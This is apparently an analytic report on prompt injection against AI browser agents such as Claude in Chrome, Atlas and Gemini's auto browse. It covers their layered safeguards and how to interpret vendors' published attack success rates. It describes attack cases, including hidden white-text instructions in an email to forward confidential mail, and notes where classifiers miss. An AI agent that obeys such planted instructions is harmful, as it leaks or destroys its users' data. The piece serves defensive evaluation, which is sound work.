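# Whether layered safeguards make AI browser agents safe enough to release

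## How browser agents are attacked and what safeguards surround them

An agentic browser is a web browser, or an extension to one, in which an AI model reads pages and clicks, types and navigates for the user. The user types a request, such as booking a table or collecting last month's invoices, into a side panel, and the model uses whatever sites it needs. Anthropic sells one as Claude in Chrome, and Google sells one as part of Gemini in Chrome. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in 2025 and has since moved its functions into other products. All three companies warn their users about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text or images in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they were the user's instructions. Each company uses several layers of safeguards against these attacks. Vendors and critics disagree about whether those layers make the product safe enough to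 release.

### What a hijacked agent can reach

Claude in Chrome began in August 2025 as Claude for Chrome, a pilot with 1,000 subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. A year later the company opened it to every paid plan, although its help pages label the version in the Chrome browser a beta. The extension takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, reads and types text, follows links and fills out forms. It uses the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

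Those logins make a hijacked browser agent more dangerous than a hijacked chatbot. A chatbot with no tools that reads a poisoned page can give a bad answer, but a person still has to act on it. A browser agent has user authority, meaning the logins, sessions and permissions it can use because it acts inside the user's browser. It can read the user's mail without a password, and the mail service can't easily tell the agent's clicks from the user's. The browser's same-origin policy normally keeps a hostile page from accessing other sites' content, but an agent is designed to work across sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warned that a compromised agent free to use any site would in effect bypass that isolation. In November 2025, Anthropic added that attackers can plant instructions in any page, advertisement or embedded document, and that a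 hijacked browser agent can take many kinds of action.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but also contains white text on a white background, which the agent can read but the user cannot see. The hidden text contains instructions to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the agent follows them, the user sees the finished drafts and no sign that any emails were forwarded.

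In tests, browser agents have followed malicious instructions planted in emails. When Anthropic tested Claude before the 2025 pilot, without its new defences, an email posing as a security notice got Claude to delete a user's messages without asking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

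### The email's path through Claude in Chrome

The first layer is the model's training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound official or urgent. It also keeps a library of attacks that beat a current model, collected from its automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, and draws on it when training later models.

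In the email example, the model reads all the text, including the white text, but has no reliable marker of who wrote each part. The user's request and the stranger's order are in the same context, and the model has to work out which one to follow. A well-trained model usually chooses correctly, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it will.

The next safeguard is a probe, a trained detector that scans what the agent has just read for likely injections. When Claude opens an email through a tool call, the probe scans the email body that the call returns. If it finds a likely attack, it adds a warning that the content is suspect, and Claude may then check with the user before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same arrangement in the company's programming agent, where the warning also directs the model back to the user's request.

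The probe leaves the email in place, so the model still reads the hidden order, now with a warning attached, and has to decide whether to follow it. The probe also learns from examples, so it may miss an attack unlike any of them. White text full of commands is fairly easy to catch, but a sentence that a real colleague might have written, asking for copies of certain messages, is harder.

If both layers fail and the model starts forwarding the mail, it has to take visible steps to open a message, choose to forward it, enter an address and send it. An action classifier runs before each step. This trained check compares the proposed action with the user's request and blocks the action if they don't match. The user asked for draft replies to meeting requests, not for confidential mail to be sent to a stranger, so the classifier can block the forwarding without any information about the white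 text. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking permission for every step.

Anthropic took this mechanism from Claude Code, where the classifier's input is unusually restricted, to the user's messages and the agent's bare tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because hostile text enters through them, and removes the agent's own prose so that a hijacked agent's arguments cannot influence the decision. A quick yes-or-no filter, tuned to err towards blocking, checks every action that reaches the classifier, and a slower step with written reasoning re-examines only the actions the filter flagged. This design also hides where information came from, so a classifier like this, applied to the email, could not tell whether an address came from the user's contacts or from the attacker.

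The browser version of the automated check is less strict than Claude Code's. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, it can see the latest screenshot, which helps it interpret a click by showing what is under the pointer. But the screenshot may also show instructions an attacker has written on the page. It would include any in ordinary black text, though probably not white text on a white background. Anthropic's argument for Claude Code, that the second check cannot see whatever fooled the first, therefore holds only partly in the browser.

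The classifier can also mistake a user's words for permission. Anthropic tested the Claude Code version on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. The sample is small, and the agents were overeager rather than hijacked, but an attacker could plausibly exploit the same error when a user's request is vague. Forwarding an email is easier to mistake for an authorized action if the user said "deal with my inbox" than if they said "draft replies to meeting requests." OpenAI advises users to avoid prompts like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" because wide latitude makes hidden instructions more effective.

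Site permissions and blocked categories are cruder safeguards. They allow access, block it, or ask the user, depending on which site the agent is trying to use. Claude in Chrome refuses adult sites and known sources of pirated material, and it asks before opening financial sites, which the 2025 pilot had blocked outright. Users can revoke access to a site, and a company's administrators can confine the agent to an approved list. None of these controls would stop the agent from forwarding the mail, because the user sent it to the mailbox and it can forward a message without leaving. An approved list would help if the hidden instruction were to paste the messages into a form on an unfamiliar website. But mailboxes and shared documents, which people are most likely to approve, are full of text written by others.

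That leaves the user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets out three modes:

- **Manually approve:** Claude asks before acting. In the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Cowork agent, it asks before each action. In the classic panel it asks the user to approve a plan first.
- **Automatically approve:** the action classifier does the reviewing, and Claude pauses for the user only when needed. This is the default in the newer panel.
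- **Skip all approvals:** Claude does not pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Some actions need explicit consent in every mode, such as granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. Others are prohibited entirely, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails. The ban on permanently deleting emails would cover the mailbox attack from Anthropic's early testing, at least if the deletion was permanent.

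Sending or forwarding an email is on neither list. The rule about sensitive information might cover forwarding, but the agent only has to type an address, and the confidential text is included automatically. So in the default mode, the agent can send the email without asking the user if the model follows the hidden instruction and the classifier misses it. Anthropic does advise users to stay close, or to consider switching to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

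One entry on the forbidden list is "Completing instructions from emails or web content", which is almost a definition of the attack. A simple rule probably could not enforce this, because software would first have to recognise which instruction came from the email, and the training and the probe are meant to solve that same problem. The legitimate task also requires some of the forbidden behaviour, since a meeting request is itself an email asking for something to happen.

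In manual mode, the user would see a prompt to approve forwarding a message to an unknown address. An attentive user would refuse even without knowing about the white text, but users may not stay attentive. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were presumably for harmless actions, so the figure does not show that users carelessly approve attacks, but Anthropic itself reports that constant prompting leads people to stop looking closely. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) raised a similar objection to the pilot, doubting that end users can reasonably be expected to make good decisions about these risks.

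### ChatGPT Atlas and Gemini in Chrome

OpenAI has discontinued Atlas. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, it announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The app's built-in browser keeps its own logins and cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The extension works in the user's regular Chrome, including sites where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. A third option, the cloud browser, runs remotely and handled only public pages at launch, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By August 2026 users could sign in to sites through it, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*.

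Atlas had similar layers of safeguards to Claude in Chrome. OpenAI trained the model against injections found by an automated attacker, designed the agent to ask before sending an email, and made it pause on some sensitive sites, such as banks, to check that the user was watching. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) also describes a logged-out mode, which removes most of the agent's authority to act as the user but doesn't work for tasks that need the user's mailbox. The successor extension asks by default before it interacts with each new website, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*.

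Google's agent is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. On 4 December 2026, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google was extending it to that tier in the United States and India. Auto browse's counterpart to the action classifier is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that receives only metadata about a proposed action and no unfiltered web content. A second classifier checks each page for injections, and another mechanism limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, though Parker noted that Chrome launched with a simpler version of that mechanism's full design. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists sending communications among the actions for which the agent "aims to ask" for confirmation.

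OpenAI and Google both list sending a message as a point where the agent should stop and ask the user, but Anthropic's default mode does not. How much protection this adds depends on what triggers the question. Google checks for sensitive sites against a fixed list, but Parker wrote that before sending messages the agent "will try to pause", which sounds more like trained behavior than an enforced rule.

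### Which layers are rules and which are trained

Parker divides Chrome's defences into deterministic and probabilistic ones. The same division works for Claude in Chrome, whose defences also differ in whether they make a hijack less likely or limit what a hijacked agent can do.

| Layer | Main effect | Learned or fixed | In the email example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lowers the chance of a hijack | Learned | May ignore the hidden order |
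| Probe | Lowers the chance of a hijack | Learned | May flag the email; the model still decides |
| Action classifier | Limits harm | Learned | May block the forwarding |
| Site permissions and blocked categories | Limit harm | Fixed | Do not apply, because the user approved the mailbox |
| User confirmation | Limits harm | Fixed for listed actions; otherwise the classifier or the user's chosen mode triggers it | Certain only in manual mode |

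This sorting is a little rough, because a blocked category also keeps the agent away from some pages that might carry an attack, and Anthropic concedes that its lists probably miss sites. But the two kinds of layer call for different evidence. Anyone can read a fixed rule and work out what it covers, and a cleverly worded email can't change it, though software bugs might. Nobody can work out a learned layer's coverage that way, and a cleverly worded email might get past it, so the only way to know how often it fails is to attack it and count the failures. In the default mode, the confidential mail depends on three learned layers for protection.

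### How testers count successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little unless the tester says what is being counted. Suppose an attacker sends 100 versions of the vendor email to one mailbox, and the agent never opens 40 of them and obeys three of the rest. The success rate is 3% of emails sent, 5% of emails read, and 100% of mailboxes, because the attacker got the confidential mail. In its November 2025 test, Anthropic allowed 100 attempts per environment and counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered, as in the 5% figure here.

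The choice of attacks matters as much as how the results are counted. A static attack set is a list of attacks written before the defence under test and not changed in response to it. The 123 test cases, covering 29 scenarios, that Anthropic ran before the pilot appear to be close to this kind. Such a set is good for comparing two versions of a product. It is much less useful for judging how a product would withstand an adaptive attacker, who knows or can probe the defence and revises the attack until it works, for example by rewriting the email after the white text fails.

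Testers use "adaptive" to describe attackers of quite different strength. Anthropic's November 2025 attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work. OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas. The model proposed an injection, received a simulated record of the agent's reasoning and actions in response, and revised the attack several times before committing to it. OpenAI does not show those reasoning records to outsiders, so its attacker had one advantage over a criminal. But Anthropic reported that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

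Anthropic holds that its defences, tested together, justify offering Claude in Chrome to every paying customer, though it tells those customers that the risk is not zero. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2025) expected the whole concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Willison replied to the argument for layered defence that if an attack is harder but still possible, someone will get through.

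## The attack success rates vendors have published

In September 2026 Anthropic published browser test results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document on capabilities and safety that it releases with each new model. None of 1,100 attempted attacks succeeded while the probes and the action classifier were running. With both switched off, 29 succeeded, or 2.64%. These figures are the company's strongest numerical evidence against Willison's objection that someone will get through, but how much they show depends mostly on where the attacks came from.

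### The September 2026 test

The test has 110 web environments that the model never saw in training. Each contains an attack, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and Anthropic chose environments where the model always encounters the attack. The attacker gets ten attempts per environment, and a program inside the environment checks whether the injection worked. Anthropic ran the models in Cowork, the agent behind the newer Claude in Chrome side panel.

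| Model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Environments broken, safeguards off | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Environments broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

For the "safeguards off" columns, Anthropic switched off the probes to measure the bare model. No Cowork customer has that configuration, because Cowork always runs the probes. Auto mode combines the probes with the action classifier, as does "Automatically approve" in the side panel. A user who chooses "Skip all approvals" has the model's training and the probes but no classifier. Neither pair of columns covers that configuration, but its attack success rate presumably lies between the two.

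Most of the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 succeeded against older models. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocks a request, an earlier model answers instead. Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks, a success rate of about one in six. Attacks succeeded in just under 1% of the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled alone. The single success against Fable 5 in auto mode also came after a switch to Opus 4.8. The filter, which Anthropic built to stop customers from misusing the model, therefore probably made it easier for a stranger to hijack, at least in this test. The attempts that triggered the filter may also have contained attacks that were harder to resist, which would make the filter's effect look larger than it was.

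Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios. This is useful because an attack success rate counts trivial and disastrous successes equally. The finding would be more reassuring if it came with the number of high-severity attacks in the set.

The bigger limitation is that the attacks are older than the defences. Professional red-teamers, people hired to attack a system and find its weaknesses, developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against later models. When Anthropic introduced this test in May 2026, it warned that the attacks "may not fully capture vulnerabilities specific to Opus 4.8 or other models." In July it still called the evaluation adaptive, but the September description omits that word for the browser test. The omission seems right, because the attack set is close to static for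 Fable 5.1 and auto mode. The zero success rate shows that attacks found against an older model no longer work, but it does not measure how the current product would fare against an adaptive attacker.

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new system card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

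### The figures from August 2025 onwards

Anthropic had been publishing attack success rates for browser use for a year before the September test. The table lists one model from each publication. Every rate is a share of test cases or attempts, not of environments.

| Published | Source of the attacks | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 prepared test cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
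| November 2025 | Automated attacker using known techniques | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Red-teamers working against Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Red-teamers, apparently the same set | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Red-teamers working against Opus 4.7 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic published the August 2025 figures with the pilot. It had rewritten the general instructions the model receives before the user's request, blocked some categories of website and begun testing classifiers. These changes roughly halved the attack success rate. Anthropic ran all the tests in the pilot's autonomous mode, in which the agent asked for confirmation less often, so the figures don't account for most of the attacks an attentive user might have caught.

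The same post also reports results for a narrower "challenge" set, which Anthropic assembled from four browser-specific attack types, including form fields that people cannot see and text in a tab's title. The mitigations reduced the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not say how many attacks the set contained. Five successes out of 14 would give 35.7%, so it may have been very small. This was the first 0% success rate Anthropic published for its browser agent, but the rate on the broader set was still 11.2%.

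In November 2025 Anthropic switched to an automated attacker and tested each model in three conditions: alone, with the safeguards from the pilot's launch, and with improved safeguards. The attack success rates for Opus 4.5 were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%, respectively. Three other models had rates of 12.0% to 13.8% alone and 1.9% to 2.4% with the improved safeguards. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means 30 or more successful attacks. Anthropic wrote at the time that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

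By May 2026, Opus 4.8's attack success rate on the automated test was close to zero, and Anthropic had commissioned the red-teamers' attacks to replace that test. The new test had 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, a figure VentureBeat rounded in a headline about a hijacked browser agent, and in 0.5% with them. Both rates count only attempts in which the model viewed the injection, and both were measured with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Anthropic also counted the environments in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. That share was 62.8% without safeguards, about twice the per-attempt rate, and 3.9% with them, about eight times the per-attempt rate.

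The May card also shows how much the safeguards' effect varied between models:

- Against Opus 4.8, they removed about 98% of successes.
- Against Opus 4.7, they removed about 90%, taking the rate from 40.0% to 4.2%.
- Against Sonnet 4.6, they removed only about half, and 23.6% of attempts still succeeded.

One likely reason is that a probe only adds a warning, which the model still has to act on. A vendor's residual rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and safeguards, and a customer who switches models can't assume the rate will stay the same.

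Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives the first results with auto mode. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments, whereas with the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 environments and on 3.70% of attempts. One of 1,290 attempts (0.08%) succeeded against Opus 4.8 in auto mode. The news site The Decoder headlined its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that the zero rate applied only with auto mode on.

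Anthropic's help page for customers gives a similar figure for Opus 4.8, a success rate of "less than 0.08%", which appears to reflect the same single success. But Anthropic describes the test there as one that "combines known effective attack techniques", which fits the automated attacker of November 2025, not the red-teamers, so customers can't tell from the page which test produced the number.

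Anthropic published the August 2026 figures with the general release of Claude in Chrome. It retired the old test because none of its attacks still worked against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or the classifier. Without safeguards, attacks that reached the model on the harder test succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With probes and the classifier running, the rate was 0% for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.3% for Fable 5.

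### Why the figures do not form one curve

The fall from 11.2% to zero in the table's last column over a year can't be read as a steady improvement. In the "safeguards off" column, the rate for the bare model rose from 8.0% in November 2025 to 31.5% the following May, after Anthropic replaced the attacks with harder ones. It then dropped below 4% in July, after Anthropic replaced the model.

The choice of attacks also affects comparisons between models. Opus 4.7 had a rate of 40.0% in May, while the older Opus 4.5 had 17.6% in August on what was probably a similar set. The red-teamers had looked for attacks that beat Opus 4.7 in particular, so that model was bound to do badly, and its higher rate doesn't show that Anthropic's models had become easier to hijack between the two versions.

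The denominator also changed. The 2025 pilot figures are shares of test cases, while the November figures and the August 2026 figures are shares of the attacks each model encountered. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models did because it took actions that led it elsewhere. Excluding the attacks a model never encountered is reasonable for measuring resistance, since an agent that never opens the poisoned page has not resisted the attack. But it also means that two models in the same chart may have faced somewhat different attacks. The July and September tests avoid this problem by using only environments in which the model always encounters the attack.

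The model that graded the November results is no longer available. Anthropic replaced it with a more capable grading pipeline and a manual review of successful attacks, which together miscount fewer failed attacks as successes. Any fall in the attack success rate since November could therefore be partly due to the change in grading.

Thinking settings are harder to correct for because their effect varies by model, so no single adjustment would make the older and newer figures comparable. Anthropic ran the November tests without extended thinking and the August 2026 tests with it, since users can't switch it off in Fable 5. In the July results, thinking raised the rate for unprotected Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% but lowered it for Opus 5 from 4.30% to 3.70%.

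Testers sometimes get these settings wrong. The security firm Gray Swan, which runs some of Anthropic's tests outside the browser, found that its Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In the corrected results, the rate for unprotected Opus 5 on a test of controlling a computer's desktop was 3.57%, up from 0.39% in the July card.

Opus 5's published attack success rate in the browser without safeguards was 3.70% in July, 3.8% in August and 2.09% in September, although the model had not changed. The September test used 110 environments instead of 129, ran the model at high effort instead of the medium effort used in August, and included answers from fallback models. Any of these differences could explain the drop, and so could chance. A reader who saw only the July and September figures might think Anthropic had improved the model by more than 40%.

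Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable. In the August results, the red-teamers' attacks had a success rate of 3.8% against Opus 5 and 17.6% against Opus 4.5, and Anthropic used the same grader for both. That is good evidence that the training has improved. Newer models don't always do better, though. On the 129 environments, with thinking on and safeguards off, the rate was 5.9% for Mythos Preview in May and 29.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, in July.

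### Old safeguards against new attacks

Two tests of Opus 4.5 are more informative about the safeguards than any of the 0% results. On the November 2025 test, the improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, or by about four fifths. In August 2026, Anthropic tested the same model against the red-teamers' attacks, and the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 reduced the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%, or by about a twentieth.

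The attacks were not the only difference between the two runs, so the comparison is not a clean experiment:

- **Thinking:** Opus 4.5 ran without extended thinking in November and with it in August. If thinking changes how the model handles the probes' warnings, it could change how useful the probes appear.
- **Product:** Anthropic ran the November test on the Chrome extension. It runs the newer browser tests in Cowork, where the agent may receive the same page in a different form.
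- **Grading:** the new grader produces fewer false successes. This probably can't explain the gap. False successes would have inflated the November rates both with and without safeguards, and removing them would make the old safeguards look even better on the old test.
- **Chance:** if the August run had about 1,290 attempts in each condition, like the May test, luck could account for the whole drop of 0.9 points, or could hide a real drop of nearly four. Attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margin is wider.

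I would not rely on the exact fraction, but the gap is too large to be sampling error, and the other differences seem unlikely to explain most of it.

The most natural explanation is that Anthropic's detectors, like any learned layer, work better against attacks similar to those they were trained on. Anthropic had trained them on attacks it knew about, and the November attacker used techniques already known to work, while the red-teamers were looking for new ones.

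An earlier set of safeguards had also done well on the test of its time but poorly on the next one. The safeguards from the pilot's launch cut successful attacks by about half on the August 2025 test. Three months later, on the automated attacker's test, what appear to be the same safeguards cut successful attacks by about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and by a twentieth for Opus 4.5.

The November safeguards may have protected users better than this comparison suggests. Testers make a test harder by keeping the attacks that get through, so older defences will almost inevitably do badly on it. Most real attackers probably reuse known tricks, which the November safeguards may have continued to stop. The 16.7% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often users would have been hijacked on the open web. The comparison does show that the safeguards' low published rate did not hold up well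 against new attacks.

Anthropic's coding tests give cleaner evidence on the same question because less changed between runs. They use an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and in September Anthropic reported results for both the existing version and a new one with longer and more varied training. On the same 40 scenarios, with the probes running, the new attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 with thinking more than fortyfold, from 0.39% to 18.21%. Anthropic considers the new attacker unrealistically strong because it trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. The runs also did not include the action classifier.

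No one has published a harder browser test since attacks on auto mode scored zero, and the earlier pattern suggests that the next set of attacks will push the rate above zero again, though it is difficult to predict how far. Auto mode adds an action classifier, which the November safeguards lacked. The classifier judges what the agent is about to do, so rewording the injection may not help an attacker much. This is a reason to expect auto mode to hold up better than the probes did alone.

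### Error rates for the action classifier

The browser results don't show how much the classifier contributes to blocking attacks. In the July and September tests, Anthropic compared a model with no safeguards to one with both the probes and the classifier, but didn't include a model with only one of the two. An attack success rate of zero with both safeguards could mean that the classifier catches nearly every attack, or that it rarely has any left to catch.

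With thinking on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with the safeguards deployed in May (about six successes) and 0.08% of the time in auto mode in July (one success). If the May safeguards consisted of the probes without the classifier, the classifier may have stopped the other five. But without thinking, successes rose from none in May to one in July, so differences of this size may be noise.

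The classifier's 17% miss rate in Claude Code was measured on overeager agents with a stricter version of the check, so multiplying it by the rate at which attacks get past the model and the probes would not give a sound estimate for the browser. Still, the miss rate makes it unlikely that the classifier is close to perfect, so the model and the probes probably account for much of the reason that auto mode had attack success rates of zero.

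The browser tables also omit false alarm rates. A classifier that blocked every action would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but nobody would use the product. In Anthropic's May coding results, with safeguards on, Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to attack than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic defended the change as a better balance between robustness and false alarms. Without a false alarm rate next to each attack success rate, outsiders can't tell whether a lower number reflects a better detector or a more cautious setting. Gains from a more cautious setting may not last, because users who are blocked too often can switch to a mode that skips the checks.

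### What other vendors publish

Other vendors have given outsiders much less to examine. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers, and only Anthropic's included an injection test for browsers:

| Developer | Models | Published injection tests, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Connectors only, using known attacks |
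| Google | Gemini 3.x | None |
| Meta | Llama | AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks |

Connectors link a model to outside services without going through a web page, so OpenAI's figure does not measure a browser agent. It is also a single score, so it does not show how the rate rises as an attacker keeps trying. In June, these documents included a published browser rate for Anthropic but not for OpenAI or Google. The comparison predates the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

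A product with no published rate may still be well defended. OpenAI must have counted its automated attacker's successes against Atlas, and Google may well have similar counts for auto browse. Vendors also have a reason to withhold rates. Anthropic published one for a configuration that Cowork customers never use, and it became a headline. But without published rates, a buyer choosing between the three products can't compare how often attacks still succeed against them, or check whether OpenAI's or Google's safeguards also lose much of their effect when the attacks change. Gray Swan runs a benchmark that puts several vendors' models through the same attacks, but its scenarios cover coding, tool use and desktop control, not browsers.

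## How much risk a small success rate leaves

In August 2025, after Anthropic's mitigations had cut the attack success rate in its browser pilot to 11.2%, Willison called that "still a catastrophic failure rate". Willison considered Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed so far and understood why people wanted browser automation, but could hardly imagine that releasing it without 100% reliable protection was a good idea. With every safeguard on, Anthropic's published rates for its newer models are now between 0% and 0.3%, but Willison's argument still applies to any rate above zero.

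The argument is that a low failure rate is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents. If a machine part fails once in a thousand uses, its owners can expect roughly that rate. But if one attack in a thousand works in a test, a criminal who finds it can send only that one. Revising, resending or copying an injection takes almost no effort. Anthropic warns in its system card for Opus 5 that a single payload on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick out victims.

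### How Willison's view moved

In June 2026, after 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an AI assistant in a public challenge, Willison (2026) accepted in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that the attacks had become much harder and that the labs' training did seem to be working. Willison still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because those failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

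This objection is narrower than the one from 2025, which covered agentic browser extensions as a whole. It doesn't rule out an agent that can only do things its user can undo. An agent logged in to someone's mailbox probably doesn't qualify, since nobody can recall a confidential message once it reaches a stranger's inbox.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code and published new test results. Willison would "love to believe" that the company had solved the problem for those users, but wanted more independent confirmation. For example, Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop an attack in which the agent installs a malicious software package as an ordinary step in running tests. By the end of the month Willison had concluded that an agent likely to attract an adversary is safe only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it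 can reach. These posts are about coding agents. A browser agent is harder to isolate, because people use it for its access to their accounts.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier changed his view in a similar way. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Eleven months later, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still held that preventing the attacks is impossible in the general case, but added that defenders were getting much better at blocking specific ones.

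### The formula for repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, 100 attempts give 63%, and 500 give more than 99%. By this calculation, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed at any nonzero rate, and a lower rate only makes it take longer. But the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from a failure that bears on the next attempt, and both assumptions are doubtful.

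Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 provide a check on the formula. They come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), the older of two Gray Swan benchmarks that Anthropic has used. ART draws on an online arena where thousands of expert red-teamers refined attacks against leading models. Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked on several models and measured how often an attacker succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The attacks aimed to breach confidentiality, give the agent competing objectives, or make it produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the figures from Anthropic's chart. The "formula" columns below start from the measured rate at one attempt.

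| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | Over 99.9% |

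The formula's estimates are too high for every model, slightly at ten attempts and by a lot at 100. Willison concluded at the time that since a single attempt worked one time in 20 and ten attempts worked one time in three, developers should design applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will get through. The measured numbers support his conclusion without the formula.

These success rates probably overstate what a stranger's web page could do. Anthropic's system card charts indirect injections separately, then adds direct attacks and jailbreaks, in which the attacker talks to the model. Adding them raised the success rate for every model. The published chart's title, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", fits the combined version better. The attacks were also unusually good. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* called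 each attempt a "very strong" attack.

### Why real curves rise more slowly

The main reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance in 63% of test cases and no attempt ever worked in the other 37%, the average attacker would succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100, which almost exactly matches the curve for Opus 4.5. Attacks on the weak cases tend to succeed early, so further attempts mostly go to cases where no attempt works. Gray Swan's real cases surely vary more smoothly than this, but any variation makes the success rate rise more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if all cases were equally weak.

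Successful attacks were clustered in Anthropic's July 2026 tests of desktop control. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios against Opus 5, with thinking on and no added safeguards. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, the attacker would have been expected to break about nine of them. Instead, it succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts at one scenario and in none of the 2,600 attempts at the other 13.

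A flatter curve is good news for the typical user, but not for a user whose work resembles the weak scenario. The average success rate understates that user's risk and overstates everyone else's. An attacker who discovers which scenario is weak will also stop trying the others.

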